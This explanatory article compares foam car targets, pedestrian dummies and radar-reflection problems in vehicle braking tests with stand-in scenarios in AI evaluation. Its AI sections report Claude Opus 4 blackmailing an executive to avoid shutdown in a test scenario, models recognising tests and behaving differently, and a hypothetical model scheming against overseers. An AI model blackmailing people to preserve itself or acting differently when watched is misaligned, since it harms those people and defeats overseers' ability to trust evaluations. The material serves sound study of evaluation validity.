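# Test stand-ins that differ from real cases, in vehicle testing and AI evaluation

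## What makes a stand-in a valid test case?

A stand-in is an object or scenario that testers use in place of a real case, such as a foam car for a real car, a dummy for a pedestrian, or an invented conversation for one with a real user. Car regulators and AI developers both depend on stand-ins to judge whether a system is safe to release. A stand-in is valid if the tested system responds to it as it would to the real case. If the system responds differently, the test still produces a score, and testers cannot tell from the score alone that the stand-in was invalid.

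On a test track, a car drives at 50 km/h towards the back of a target that looks like a parked Ford Fiesta. The target is made of foam panels in a printed vinyl skin and stands on a low motorised platform. The approaching car has automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when the sensors indicate an imminent collision. If the car stops in time, it passes the run. If not, it hits the target, and the test crew puts the panels back together. *3D Car Target for Future Vehicle Testing*, by Grover, Avery and Silberling, describes the target's origin. The European consumer-testing programme Euro NCAP, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA and the US insurers' institute IIHS wanted a car target they could all use, and the project settled on a design by the firm Dynamic Research. Testers now call it the Global Vehicle Target (GVT).

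A test of a language model can have the same structure. In *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study by the AI developer Anthropic, the model plays "Alex", an agent that oversees email at Summit Bridge, an invented company with invented employees. The company's emails show that an executive named Kyle Johnson plans to shut Alex down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The testers record whether the model writes to Johnson and threatens to expose him. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 of 100 runs.

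Neither test would be practical with the real thing. Driving one car into another is dangerous and destroys both. In *Vehicle Test Device Radar Return Characteristics*, Zeits reports hitting two makes of car target 50 times each at 20 km/h with little effect on their radar echo. Repeatability also matters because a manufacturer that fails a test will want to run the same test again. For this reason, test devices were specified in the proposal that led to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which requires these systems on new light vehicles in the US from September 2029.

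Real cases can also be too rare to observe directly. US police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, with 1,798 deaths, but testers can't predict where the next one will happen and have instruments waiting there. Real cases of an email agent blackmailing someone are even rarer, and Anthropic knew of none when it published its study.

### From input to score

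An AEB system works in three steps, which Zeits sums up as perception, classification and response. Cameras, radar and sometimes lidar (ranging by laser) pick up light and echoes from the road ahead. Software then works out whether the signals come from an object, what kind it is, where its nearest edge is and how fast the gap is closing. If a crash is imminent, the system brakes, or adds force when the driver is braking too gently. An early error affects the later steps, so a car that classifies the target as a bridge or road sign may not brake, even if its brakes are good. The test result alone ("contact") does not show which step failed. NHTSA also runs tests in which the car must not brake hard for something harmless.

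In a language-model evaluation, the input is a prompt or a simulated environment with files, an inbox and tools to call. A person, a program or another model then scores the transcript of the model's replies and actions. Anthropic scored its transcripts with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and some fixed text-matching rules. In its first demonstration, a model operated an actual desktop by reading screenshots and clicking a virtual mouse. That was too cumbersome for hundreds of runs on many models, so the main experiments supplied the emails as structured text. The text version was in effect a stand-in for the desktop version, which was itself a stand-in for an office.

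Some newer evaluations are unscripted. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes frameworks in which one model, the auditor, leads the tested model through an invented scenario turn by turn, and a judge model scores the transcript afterwards. The auditor can follow up on whatever the tested model does. It also writes much of what the tested model sees, so the auditor's phrasing habits become part of the stand-in.

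### The validity gap

Let x be a case and f(x) the system's response to it, written as a number: 1 if the car stops short and 0 if it hits, or 1 if the model sends the threat and 0 if it does not. The validity gap is the average response to the stand-ins minus the average response to the real cases they represent:

validity gap = E_standin[f(x)] − E_real[f(x)]

E stands for the expected value, the average over many cases. Suppose a car stops for the foam target in 95% of approaches and would stop for real cars in 80%. The gap is then 15 percentage points, and running the test more often doesn't reduce it. Extra runs only make the estimate of the foam-target average more precise. For example, a pass rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 points over 100 runs and 0.4 points over 10,000.

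That second average is the hard one to get. Rear-end crashes at least have a population of real cases, but for Summit Bridge it is unclear whether the population would be every email agent in use or only those that learn of an affair and their own replacement on the same day. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) use a measure closely related to the validity gap. They subtract a model's score in contexts like deployment, meaning real tasks from real users, from its score on the same task in test-like contexts. The validity gap is broader because it also counts differences in the task itself. They point out that some tasks exist only as tests, so nobody can construct a defensible real context to compare with. For those tasks, the gap cannot be measured.

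They also prove that an evaluator cannot detect the difference from a single pooled score. For example, one model might score 1 in every test-like context and 0 in every deployment-like one, while another scores ½ everywhere. Both average ½ on an even mixture of the two contexts, but the differential is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. To tell the models apart, an evaluator has to measure the two contexts separately, which is impossible with a test built only from stand-ins because it leaves out the deployment-like context.

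The scoring standard also has to stay the same. If a judge model marks polished synthetic transcripts more harshly than messy real ones, the average scores will differ even if the tested model behaves the same way in both. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore require that the same response to the same task get the same score in either context, unless the context is part of what the evaluator means to score.

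### Realistic to whom?

A stand-in can differ from a real case without making the test less valid, provided the tested system's response doesn't depend on the difference. Each case x consists of cues c, which are the features the system uses, and everything else, u. The system's response f(x) depends only on the cues, so f(x) = g(c) for some function g, and the average response depends only on which cues occur and how often. If the stand-ins have the same mix of cues as the real cases, the validity gap is zero, however much they differ in u.

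Whether a difference between a stand-in and a real car matters can depend on the sensor. The foam car, for instance, has no engine. A camera behind it cannot detect this, but a radar might, because a real car's axles, powertrain and exhaust reflect a little of its signal.

People are poor judges of whether a stand-in is valid, because the cues they look for may not match what the system under test detects. In April 2016 the developers of the car target brought a revised version to a workshop, with better graphics and more radar-reflective material. It was better overall, but it had a fault that nobody standing beside it would have noticed. When test cars approached from behind, reflections from inside the target made the radar software register it as "a queue of vehicle rear ends", as Grover and colleagues put it, at spacings that real vehicles could not have.

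The cues that affect behaviour also differ between language models. In the main blackmail scenario, Anthropic gave the model a goal, serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. When the researchers removed the goal and left only the threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 86%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 80% to about zero. Because the same edit affected the two models so differently, no one could have judged the scenario's realism for every model just by reading it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the right standard: a simulation is realistic enough when the model's behaviour in it indicates its behaviour in similar deployment situations. How lifelike the emails seem to a human reader is at best a clue to whether the simulation meets that standard.

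### Three ways a stand-in fails

The simplest failure is a missing or added cue. The car target's internal reflections were an added cue. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect something similar in the blackmail tests, where the model may treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it the way AI characters behave in the fiction it was trained on. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude, a detail most human readers would overlook. Further training on stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the rates of misbehavior, which fits the hypothesis, though such stories might also improve a model's conduct generally. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a plainer example, the AI Security Institute's finding that scores for sycophancy, the tendency to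 tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. A test that used only questions would give misleading scores for a model whose real users mostly make statements.

A system can also fit the stand-in too closely. The stand-in may have been sound at first, but developers have trained or tuned the system on it, or on very similar cases, and the improvement does not extend to other cases. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turns down temptations much like those in the test, and misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. Transcripts that also showed good reasoning reduced it to about 3%. Yet training on such near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits that the researchers had held out. The first average in the formula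 changed with no detectable change in the second, although the held-out audits are also stand-ins and so give only indirect evidence about real use. A different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, matched the best result with far less text and did better on a broader assessment.

Carmakers can fit a system to a test target without acting in bad faith. Euro NCAP planned to give them a year between the final design of the car target and the first official tests. This was reasonable, but it would also let engineers tune a braking system to that one target. Grover and colleagues acknowledge that using a variety of targets around the world might have made systems more robust.

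Test recognition occurs when a system detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Neither a mismatched cue nor a close fit requires this. For example, a radar that misreads foam has no representation of a test.

The best-known case of a system recognising a test is the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, over which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. The software inferred a laboratory emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is running on rollers. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, it switched the full emissions controls on only during the test, and in normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. In the statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen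 admitted that its employees had designed the software from 2006 onwards to recognise the standard drive cycles, which US regulators publish. When some engineers objected in autumn 2006, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told the people in the meeting, in substance, not to get caught.

A vehicle needed only a few sensor readings and a branch in its code to detect a test. With language models, nobody has to write that branch. A model trained on enormous amounts of text may learn what tests look like, and training may then lead it to behave differently in them. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from deployment "evaluation awareness". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses "evaluability" for the property that such awareness threatens, which is that results from before release carry over to the released model.

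A model that behaves perfectly in invented dilemmas and worse elsewhere might have learned good conduct only for that kind of dilemma, or it might have learned to recognise the dilemma as a test. These failures can be hard to tell apart from outside because they would produce the same scores, but they need different remedies. Fresh scenarios that the developers have never seen would expose a narrow fit, although a model that recognises tests in general could pass those too.

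### Which way the gap runs

An artificial test can make a system look better than it is, as Volkswagen's did, or worse. The 2016 car target could have made a good braking system look bad by causing it to misjudge where the rear of the car was. A positive gap makes the system look better than it is if f counts successful stops, but worse if f counts misbehaviour.

Anthropic's blackmail rates could overstate or understate how often models would blackmail people in real use. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they ruled out honest alternatives, for example by implying that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Johnson's mind. A 96% rate under those conditions doesn't estimate how often email agents blackmail people. But when the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed far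 more often in the runs where it wrote that the situation was real. Anthropic concluded that its figures might understate misbehaviour in less artificial settings, but warned that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused its behaviour. The two errors could also cancel out, so the test rate could be close to the real one even if the test is unrealistic in both ways.

A safety claim can be false if the test makes the system look safer than it is. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model schemes, meaning that it covertly works against its overseers, in 5% of cases during an evaluation, and the developer's limit for deployment is 10%. The model passes, but if the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of cases in deployment, and the gap between the two rates is 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.20.

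## Why does a target that looks right to a person look wrong to a radar?

A person judges a foam car by its outline, its colours and the tail lights printed on its skin, and a camera uses much the same information. A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. Most of a car's echo comes from a handful of places where metal faces the sensor. Karlsson, Toss and colleagues (2018) call these places "hot spots" in *HiFi Radar Target*. They point out that builders of soft targets usually copy what the human eye sees, which may be good enough for a camera but fails for a radar.

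### What each sensor receives

A camera collects the visible light that an object reflects, so its image depends on the object's shape, size and clothing or paint, and on the lighting. A single camera doesn't measure distance directly, but distance can be calculated from the difference between the two views of a stereo pair. Lidar sends out laser pulses in the near infrared, just beyond what people can see, and times their return. A thermal camera detects the far-infrared radiation (8 to 14 micrometres) that objects emit because they are warm. Most car radars now work at around 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 mm. The delay of the echo gives the object's distance, its shift in frequency gives the speed towards or away from the sensor, and its strength depends on the object's material, shape and size.

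A target's appearance is a poor guide to how it reflects even near-infrared light, which is right next to visible light in the spectrum. *CATS D3.4 Bicyclist Target Specifications* (Fritz, Wimmer and van Montfort, 2016) specifies the same near-black colour for a dummy cyclist's shirt and tyres. But the shirt has to reflect 40 to 60% of near-infrared light, as much as the dummy's skin, and the tyres only 3 to 9%. A builder who matched both by eye could get the lidar echo wrong by roughly a factor of ten.

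Doric (2017), in *A Generalised Approach to Active Pedestrian Safety Testing*, instead defines a dummy's realism by the correlation between the signal a car's sensor system produces for the dummy and the signal it produces for a real pedestrian. The closer the correlation is to 1, the better the dummy. This is the right kind of standard, but a correlation of 1 doesn't prove that the signals are identical, though Doric treats it as proof. Correlation measures whether two signals rise and fall together. It would still be 1 if the dummy's echo were always ten times as strong as the person's, and a difference like that changes how far away a radar can detect the object.

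### From echo strength to detection range

An object's radar cross section (RCS) measures how strongly it reflects radar back to the sensor. It is given in square metres or in decibels relative to one square metre (dBsm). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 10 m² is 10 dBsm and 0.1 m² is −10 dBsm.

The radar equation connects RCS to the power of the echo. A radar transmits power P_t, which its antenna concentrates in one direction by a factor G, the gain. At distance R the wave has spread over a sphere of area 4πR², so each square metre there receives P_t·G/(4πR²). The target intercepts the power that falls on its RCS, σ, and by the definition of RCS sends it back as if evenly in all directions. The echo spreads over a second sphere of area 4πR², and the antenna collects what falls on its effective area, Gλ²/(4π), where λ is the wavelength. Multiplying these together gives the received power:

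P_r = P_t · G² · λ² · σ / ((4π)³ · R⁴)

The distance appears to the fourth power because the wave spreads out twice, once on the way there and once on the way back. If the radar needs at least a power P_min to register an object, its greatest range is

R_max = [P_t · G² · λ² · σ / ((4π)³ · P_min)]^(1/4)

For a given radar, then, detection range grows with the fourth root of RCS.

Detection range varies with the fourth root of radar cross-section (RCS). If a target's RCS is 10 dB below the real car's, or a tenth of it, a radar that detects the car at 150 m detects the target at about 84 m. At a closing speed of 100 km/h, that delays detection by about 2.4 seconds. A target 10 dB too strong would be detectable at 267 m. The ISO standard for car targets allows errors of 10 dB either way, which the parts supplier ZF told NHTSA could cause a system to misclassify the object. Smaller errors matter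 much less, since halving the RCS shortens the range by only 16%.

The calculation of radar cross-section (RCS) assumes free space. On a road, part of the echo also bounces off the tarmac, and the direct and reflected waves reinforce or cancel each other depending on the distance and the height of the sensor. A single RCS reading can therefore be very inaccurate. Karlsson and colleagues compared ways of correcting for this and found that taking the highest value within a sliding window of distances left a smaller error than smoothing the readings or measuring from one height.

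The reading also changes at close range, where the beam no longer covers the whole object. Fritz and colleagues explain that the RCS a car's radar measures for a cyclist varies with distance, although the true RCS does not. They therefore require the dummy's reflectivity to be spread evenly over its body. A dummy with all its reflective material in the chest could have the correct total and still give the wrong reading from a few metres away.

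### Transparent fabric and bright metal

The fabrics of soft targets are nearly transparent to radar at 77 GHz. Unless the builder adds reflective material, most of the wave passes through the printed skin, and the radar receives a much weaker echo than it would from a steel body. The parts that the builder meant to hide can also reflect far too much. Karlsson and colleagues list metal supports, measuring equipment inside the target and the system that moves it.

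A small piece of metal is enough to make a target look wrong to a radar. A flat metal plate of area A that faces the radar squarely has an RCS of 4πA²/λ², where λ is the radar's wavelength. For a plate ten centimetres square at 77 GHz, that is about 83 m², whereas Fritz and colleagues specify −5 to 5 dBsm, or roughly 0.3 to 3 m², for the dummy rider seen from the side. Turning the plate by a few degrees sends nearly all of its echo away from the radar. This is partly why the RCS of a car, real or foam, can change abruptly with the viewing angle.

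The platforms that carry the targets also had this problem. Karlsson and colleagues called their RCS "huge" for a radar facing one of their sides squarely. The project fitted ramps at 22 degrees to the ground, which deflected the incoming wave upwards and cut the echo significantly. But the target above the platform is hollow. To study what the deflected wave does there, the team covered a foam cube in aluminium foil and put a small metal ramp underneath, so that the wave would bounce around inside. Lining the cube with a radar-absorbing textile reduced the number of reflections that the radar registered. The ramp could therefore replace an echo from the platform with echoes from inside the target, the kind of fault that had made the 2016 car target look like a queue of vehicles, so it is safer to measure the target and platform together than to approve each separately.

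### Thirty-seven cars and four targets

NHTSA had earlier measured the first version of its foam car and found its radar cross-section (RCS) statistically acceptable, but only from behind. Karlsson and colleagues objected that this supports only rear-end tests. When a car crosses a junction or cuts in from another lane, the hot spots change quickly in strength and position as the angle changes.

The project therefore measured real cars from all sides. The supplier Autoliv coordinated the measurements, which covered 37 vehicles and four soft targets. The vehicles came from 16 manufacturers, dated from 2002 to 2017 and included at least one from each of the nine European market segments. Twelve came from a single manufacturer, so the sample was broad but did not match the traffic on any particular road. For every viewing angle, the team recorded the strength of each reflection and the distance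 and direction it came from.

For the simpler comparison, of strength, the team plotted RCS against angle for the smaller cars, which the targets imitated, alongside the targets' curves. To compare where the reflections came from, they traced each one back to its origin on the vehicle and divided the area into ten-centimetre squares. They then added up the reflections in each square, in ten-degree steps from the front of the vehicle to the back. Half a circle was enough because they assumed that cars are symmetrical. One set of maps showed the summed strength and another the number of detections. The team then compared the combined map of all 37 vehicles with the map for each target.

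The maps can show errors that are not visible in a single RCS value. Two objects with the same total RCS may reflect from different places, so a braking system that measures distance to the strongest reflection would brake at different moments for each.

Karlsson and colleagues describe the mismatch between soft targets and real cars as large and attribute it to fabric that is transparent to radar and metal that reflects it. They published the comparisons as plots, without a summary number for how far each target was off, so the project supports a claim about what goes wrong and where to look for it but gives no decibel value to put into the radar equation. The project also made less progress on better targets than planned because reliable measuring methods came late, and until then nobody could tell whether a modified target was an improvement.

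A soft target may also change shape once it moves. In a first trial, the team drove a radar at 70 km/h past a target moving at 50 km/h to find out whether wind and vibration altered the reflections, but did not analyse the data in detail. Imperfect shapes and materials may make soft cars differ considerably from real ones for cameras too, according to a project description that the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova published for a sister project on optical sensors.

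### Moving legs and turning wheels

A pedestrian reflects radar much more weakly than a car, but the strength of the echo isn't enough to identify one. Bartsch and colleagues (2012) note in *Pedestrian recognition using automotive radar sensors* that the raw data from a slow walker can be almost identical to the data from a small fixed object such as a traffic sign. Movement helps to distinguish them. An object moving towards the radar at speed v shifts the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength. At 77 GHz, that is about 514 Hz for every metre per second. A walker's torso moves fairly steadily, but one foot is planted on the ground while the other swings forward faster than the body. The echo therefore contains a spread of shifts, called micro-Doppler, that changes with every step. A rigid dummy on a moving platform returns a single shift, as any rigid object would,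 because all its parts move at the same speed.

Euro NCAP began testing braking for pedestrians in 2016. That March, the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International reported that the European associations of carmakers and suppliers had helped develop a dummy with two moving legs, because static dummies did not reproduce the characteristics of a moving pedestrian. They published the specification so that anyone could build one. In the Euro NCAP version that Doric describes, a motor on each side of the hips drives the upper leg, the lower leg swings passively, and the arms stay still. Pose also matters to cameras. Doric reports that an EU project that assessed earlier dummies found that video-based systems had trouble detecting those without a realistic posture.

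NHTSA also requires moving legs on its walking dummies. Porsche supported this in its comments on the rule, citing micro-Doppler. The parts supplier Aptiv pointed out that people standing beside a road move slightly too, and suggested adding some upper-body movement to the stationary dummy. NHTSA declined because there was no agreed standard for such movement and it had no experience testing with it. The standing dummy is therefore stiller than a standing person, which matters only if the car's software uses these small movements.

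On a bicycle, the wheels produce the effect. The rim of a rolling wheel is momentarily at rest where it touches the road, and its top moves forward at twice the speed of the bicycle. When a cyclist rides at 15 km/h, parts of the wheels therefore move at every speed from 0 to 30 km/h, and the radar picks up the component of each speed along its line of sight. Fritz and colleagues require both wheels of the dummy bicycle to turn at the correct speed, with the main reflections coming from the rims. They leave out pedalling legs because real cyclists often coast.

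The motorcyclist target gained turning wheels later, as its manufacturer, 4activeSystems, describes in *Euro NCAP certified version of motorcyclist target with microdoppler properties*. The original target appeared in late 2019, and the industry then asked for micro-Doppler because radars could use it to classify moving objects. The new wheels turn at the correct speed even while the target brakes, and Euro NCAP approved them after a workshop in June 2022, in time for its 2023 tests. The company claims "very high similarity" to real objects but gives no figures. A target can become less valid without changing if radar software begins to use a cue that the target lacks, as happened here between 2019 and 2022.

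### One dummy against five people

*Investigation of the Radar Cross-Section and its Optimization Potential for ADAS Tests* (Magai, Molnar and colleagues, 2025) compares a dummy with five real people. The researchers had built the dummy, a 1.8 m foam figure with a polyester cover, and tested it on its moving platform. A radar on a Nissan Leaf measured the dummy and each person in turn at every metre from 30 m down to 5 m. Each measurement lasted 30 seconds and gave about 410 readings, for 65,256 in all.

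The dummy's average radar cross-section at each of the 26 distances correlated moderately with the people's, at 0.522, so one set of averages accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other. The two were fairly close between 5 and 15 m. Beyond 15 m the dummy mostly reflected more than the people did, and the difference grew with distance. Most of the dummy's averages lay between 0 and 10 dBsm, while most of the people's lay between 0 and 2 dBsm. By the radar equation, a dummy that reflects 6 dB more than a person can be detected from 1.4 times as far away.

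Magai and colleagues conclude that their dummy can stand in for a person between 5 and 15 m. That range is narrow for braking tests, because a car that slows at 9 m/s² needs about 15 m to stop from 60 km/h. Its system has to recognise the pedestrian from farther away, where this dummy was too reflective. If the car therefore detects the dummy sooner than it would a person, and brakes sooner, the test makes the car look safer than it is.

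The team tested only one dummy, one radar and one platform. They always measured the dummy on its platform, so either could have caused the excess. The reference group was also small, and a different five people might have given a different average. Laboratory measurements that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre completed in 2012 showed that a pedestrian's height significantly affects RCS, particularly at 77 GHz.

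### A dummy without body heat

An unheated dummy is roughly the same temperature as its surroundings. This makes no difference to an ordinary camera, a radar or a lidar, because they do not measure body heat. A thermal camera relies on body heat, so an unheated dummy could make a good thermal system fail.

When NHTSA was preparing its 2024 rule, it asked whether the dummies should have thermal characteristics. Owl AI and Teledyne, which both sell thermal cameras, said that far-infrared radiation makes pedestrians easy to distinguish from other objects. The motorists' organisation AAA also supported a thermal specification, especially for night tests. NHTSA agreed that the matter might deserve future consideration but said it lacked the research to write a test procedure for heated dummies. Its compliance tests therefore do not require them, although developers of thermal sensors use them,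 according to the *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* from 4activeSystems, which sells test dummies.

Later that year the testing firm VSI Labs, working with the thermal-camera maker Teledyne FLIR, ran NHTSA's pedestrian scenarios with heated dummies. It compared three 2024 production cars, equipped with radar, ordinary cameras or both, with a Ford Fusion research vehicle that carried a thermal camera, a high-definition radar and an ordinary camera. According to Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report*, only the research vehicle passed all the tests at night. Accounts of the daytime results differ. According to one version of Teledyne FLIR's summary and the report in Automotive Testing Technology International, every system passed. According to the other version of the summary, only the research vehicle and one production car passed every test.

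The night result is plausible, since a thermal camera does not need headlights and about three quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. But it is weak evidence for the size of the benefit, because Teledyne FLIR sells the camera that performed best. The research vehicle also differed from the others in its radar and software, so the thermal camera may not account for all of the improvement. The company calls the heated dummies realistic, but its summary does not compare their heat pattern with that of real people. A dummy warmer or more evenly heated than a clothed person on a cold night could make a thermal system look better than it is, and an unheated dummy could make it look worse.

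### When the sensors disagree

Many cars combine a camera with radar or lidar. In the arrangement Doric describes, the camera identifies the pedestrian, and the system then takes the distance to that part of the scene from the radar or lidar. NHTSA notes that manufacturers also combine and filter data from several sensors to prevent needless braking. The sensors usually agree about real objects. A stand-in that looks real to one sensor but not to another makes them disagree, and the outcome depends on how the software resolves the conflict.

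Suppose that the camera and the radar each recognise a real car in 95% of approaches, independently. The camera also recognises the foam target 95% of the time, but the radar recognises it only 60% of the time. A system that brakes only when both sensors report a car would respond to 90% of real cars and 57% of targets. A system that brakes when either sensor reports a car would respond to 99.8% of real cars and 98% of targets. The same defect in the target therefore produces a validity gap of −33 percentage points for the first system and about −2 for the second. A carmaker who compared the two systems on this target would greatly overestimate the difference between them on the road.

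An echo that is too strong can have the opposite effect. If a platform reflects more than the dummy on top of it, a system that relies heavily on radar may brake for the platform. A system that relies mainly on its camera would gain less from the stronger echo. Honda told NHTSA that the camera is the primary sensor for detecting pedestrian targets, so a pedestrian dummy with the wrong RCS might distort such a car's results only slightly.

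A camera and a radar can also place the same target in different positions. To combine a camera image with a radar echo, a system must first match them to the same object. Mobileye, which makes camera-based driving systems, advised NHTSA to check how accurately the target's side edges appear to radar, because correct edges lower the risk of a false match with the camera or another sensor. If the echo comes from the wrong place, the software may treat one target as two objects or assign the wrong distance to the object the camera detected.

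Testers usually cannot predict which of these things will happen. Even Volvo Cars, which took part in the HiFi project, often had to treat its supplier's radar processing as a black box. Matching the target to real cars sensor by sensor is safer, because it removes the conflict whatever rule the software uses.

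## How was the standard car target designed and checked?

The target for the first braking tests only had to resemble a car from behind. In Germany, rear-end collisions made up about 15% of accidents with injuries, and in roughly two thirds of them the cars overlapped by more than two thirds of their width. A straight approach to the back of a car therefore covered most of these crashes. *Development of a test target for AEB systems* (Sandner, 2013) gives these figures and describes how the German motoring club ADAC built a target for such tests.

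### Balloon cars and rear-end shells

ADAC began with a balloon car that the parts supplier Continental had made for tests with a stationary target. It had an air chamber at each end, joined by four tubes that crumpled on impact, and a car could hit it at 50 km/h without damage. To make it move, ADAC put it on a sled on a ladder frame, which a car towed. When the test car hit the balloon, the sled slid forwards along the frame.

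For its first consumer tests, ADAC wanted nearly every AEB system on the market to detect the balloon, so that it could compare the systems under the best conditions. It fitted corner reflectors, which send radar back the way it came, at the lower left and right. Manufacturers then tried the balloon with their own sensors in several rounds of joint tests. ADAC now wanted a target that was hard to detect and as close as possible to a real vehicle, two aims that can conflict. For the final version, in May 2012, it chose a silver cover because silver would be the hardest colour for a camera to recognise in bright daylight. A target chosen for its difficulty represents hard cases better than the average one, so a system might stop for it less often than for real cars, even though many real cars are silver.

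The joint tests also led ADAC to change the target's radar echo. The response was better without the two outer corner reflectors, so ADAC replaced them with a single reflector in the centre. The alloy sled reflected more radar than a real car would, so ADAC covered it with absorbing foam. Euro NCAP adopted the resulting target as the Euro NCAP Vehicle Target (EVT) for its tests from 2014.

ADAC, Volvo and the British insurers' research centre Thatcham Research also compared this version with a real car. They drove a Volvo V60 at about 20 km/h towards the target and towards a Volkswagen Touran, and recorded the confidence level that the V60's radar and camera system assigned to each object. Sandner gives the results only as a plot, and they cover only one test car and one real car. Still, the test directly compared a system's response to the stand-in with its response to a real car, which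 most of the later checks did not do.

NHTSA instead built a rigid target, the Strikeable Surrogate Vehicle (SSV). Its carbon-fibre and Kevlar shell is shaped from a scan of a 2011 Ford Fiesta and wrapped in vinyl that imitates paint. The tail lights and reflectors come from the production car, the rear window is tinted glass, and a foam bumper softens the impact. *A Test Track Comparison of the Global Vehicle Target and NHTSA's Strikeable Surrogate Vehicle* (Snyder, Forkenbrock and colleagues, 2019) notes that the rigid body keeps the same shape over time for both cameras and radar. After radar measurements in 2012, NHTSA (2013) judged the SSV a viable surrogate for approaches from behind.

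### Reflectors on a foam body

The Michigan Tech Research Institute, the University of Michigan's transportation institute and a Toyota safety research centre began by measuring real cars. They chose 25 vehicles, partly by how often each appeared in US crash records and partly to cover more classes of vehicle. They scanned the rear of each from 40 m away, at a range of angles, with a radar 45 cm above the ground, a typical height for a car radar. Michigan Tech Research Institute's *Characterization of Automotive Radar Reflectivity for W-Band Systems* lists the parts that reflected most, including the bumper, the recess around the licence plate, the muffler, the rear axle and suspension, and the join between the rear window and the roof.

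The team then built a 32 kg foam car. Foam reflects little radar, so they could control where the echo came from by placing reflectors of suitable size and shape where real cars reflect most strongly. LeBlanc, Gilbert and colleagues (2013), in *Advanced surrogate target development for evaluating pre-collision systems*, call the body "radar-neutral" and name three requirements that conflicted: the target had to survive fast impacts, reflect like a real car, and be cheap and simple to make and use.

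To check the result, the team compared the target with the same pool of cars. Buller, Wilson and colleagues (2013), in *Radar scattering design elements for a pre-collision system surrogate target*, fitted the readings from each vehicle and each target to a Weibull distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters. It gives the share of readings below a strength x as

F(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/a)^b)

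where a sets the scale and b the shape. For each object they chose the a and b that made the actual readings most probable. The team then used its statistical models to work out how a hypothetical detector would perform. Such a detector reports a vehicle whenever the echo exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms but more misses, so each object has a curve that relates one error rate to the other. The foam car's curve was reasonable beside those of the most and least detectable cars in the pool.

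This method has the advantage of starting with what a radar receives, but its final check was lenient. A target as easy to detect as the most detectable of 25 cars would have passed too. The hypothetical detector also decided only whether a vehicle was present. It did not estimate where the vehicle's rear was, and that estimate was what went wrong with the Global Vehicle Target.

The GVT has a different origin from this foam car. Its developers mainly modified an existing foam car until the industry accepted it. Michigan Tech used its measuring process to evaluate the SSV and later scanned the GVT.

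### Three candidates and an unexpected echo

By 2015 the rear-end targets no longer met testers' needs. *Testing Advanced Crash Avoidance Technologies with 3D Surrogate Vehicles* (Forkenbrock, 2016) lists the situations NHTSA wanted to test next, including junctions, oncoming traffic and offset rear-end crashes. All of these need a target that looks right from several sides. According to *Exploring the Practical Limits of Multi-Actor Test Track Evaluations* (Manahan and Forkenbrock, 2020), the earlier vehicle targets, including balloon cars and the SSV, could be used only in straight-line tests.

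Accounts of the balloon car differ. Dynamic Research Inc., which developed the GVT, warns in its patent *To a soft collision partner (aka soft car)* that the balloon car is prone to bursting in fast impacts and that its fluttering surface can confuse sensors. ADAC reported no damage at up to 50 km/h and no trouble with wind. Each had an interest in the target it was describing, and they may have had different speeds in mind.

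The search for a replacement began with a two-day workshop at Thatcham in July 2015. According to Grover and colleagues, fifteen carmakers and suppliers attended. Dynamic Research brought two foam-panel cars, one modelled on a Ford Fiesta and one on a Smart. The Austrian firm DSD brought a frame of air tubes under a cover printed to look like a Mercedes C-Class. The visitors drove towards each target from various angles, mostly while it stood still, and the organisers supplied a real Fiesta for comparison.

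Each company then rated the radar and visual realism of every combination of target and platform as good (needing no further work), acceptable (would benefit from some work) or poor (not an acceptable representation of a real vehicle). The organisers removed the companies' names before combining the ratings. Every combination needed improvement on radar, and the visitors wanted the echo to come from the target, not from the platform underneath. The foam cars looked better than the air-tube car because their surfaces stayed firm, especially in motion. The organisers chose the Fiesta, which had the general shape of many cars around the world and was small enough to rebuild easily.

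In January 2016 Forkenbrock reported that limited tests with the SSV and the foam cars had produced "nearly identical AEB performance" in rear-end scenarios. Yet the companies at the workshop had found faults in the radar echo of every candidate. Either those faults made little difference to the braking systems tested, or there were too few tests to show their effect.

Dynamic Research took a revised Fiesta target, with stiffer surfaces and new wheel blocks, to the second workshop in April 2016. Radar software identified this version as a line of car rears.

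The false queue appears because a radar calculates distance from the delay of the echo. If a wave bounces around inside the target before it leaves, the echo arrives late and the radar places its source too far away. For example, if two panels inside the target are 2 m apart, a wave that makes one extra round trip between them travels 4 m further, so its echo appears to come from 2 m behind the first. Each further round trip adds another 2 m, which produces a row of evenly spaced echoes.

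In a real car, the echoes from further along the body are usually weaker than the echo from the rear. In the revised target, they were so strong that the software could not reliably locate the rear end. The patent also warns that a test car might not recognise the target as a moving object.

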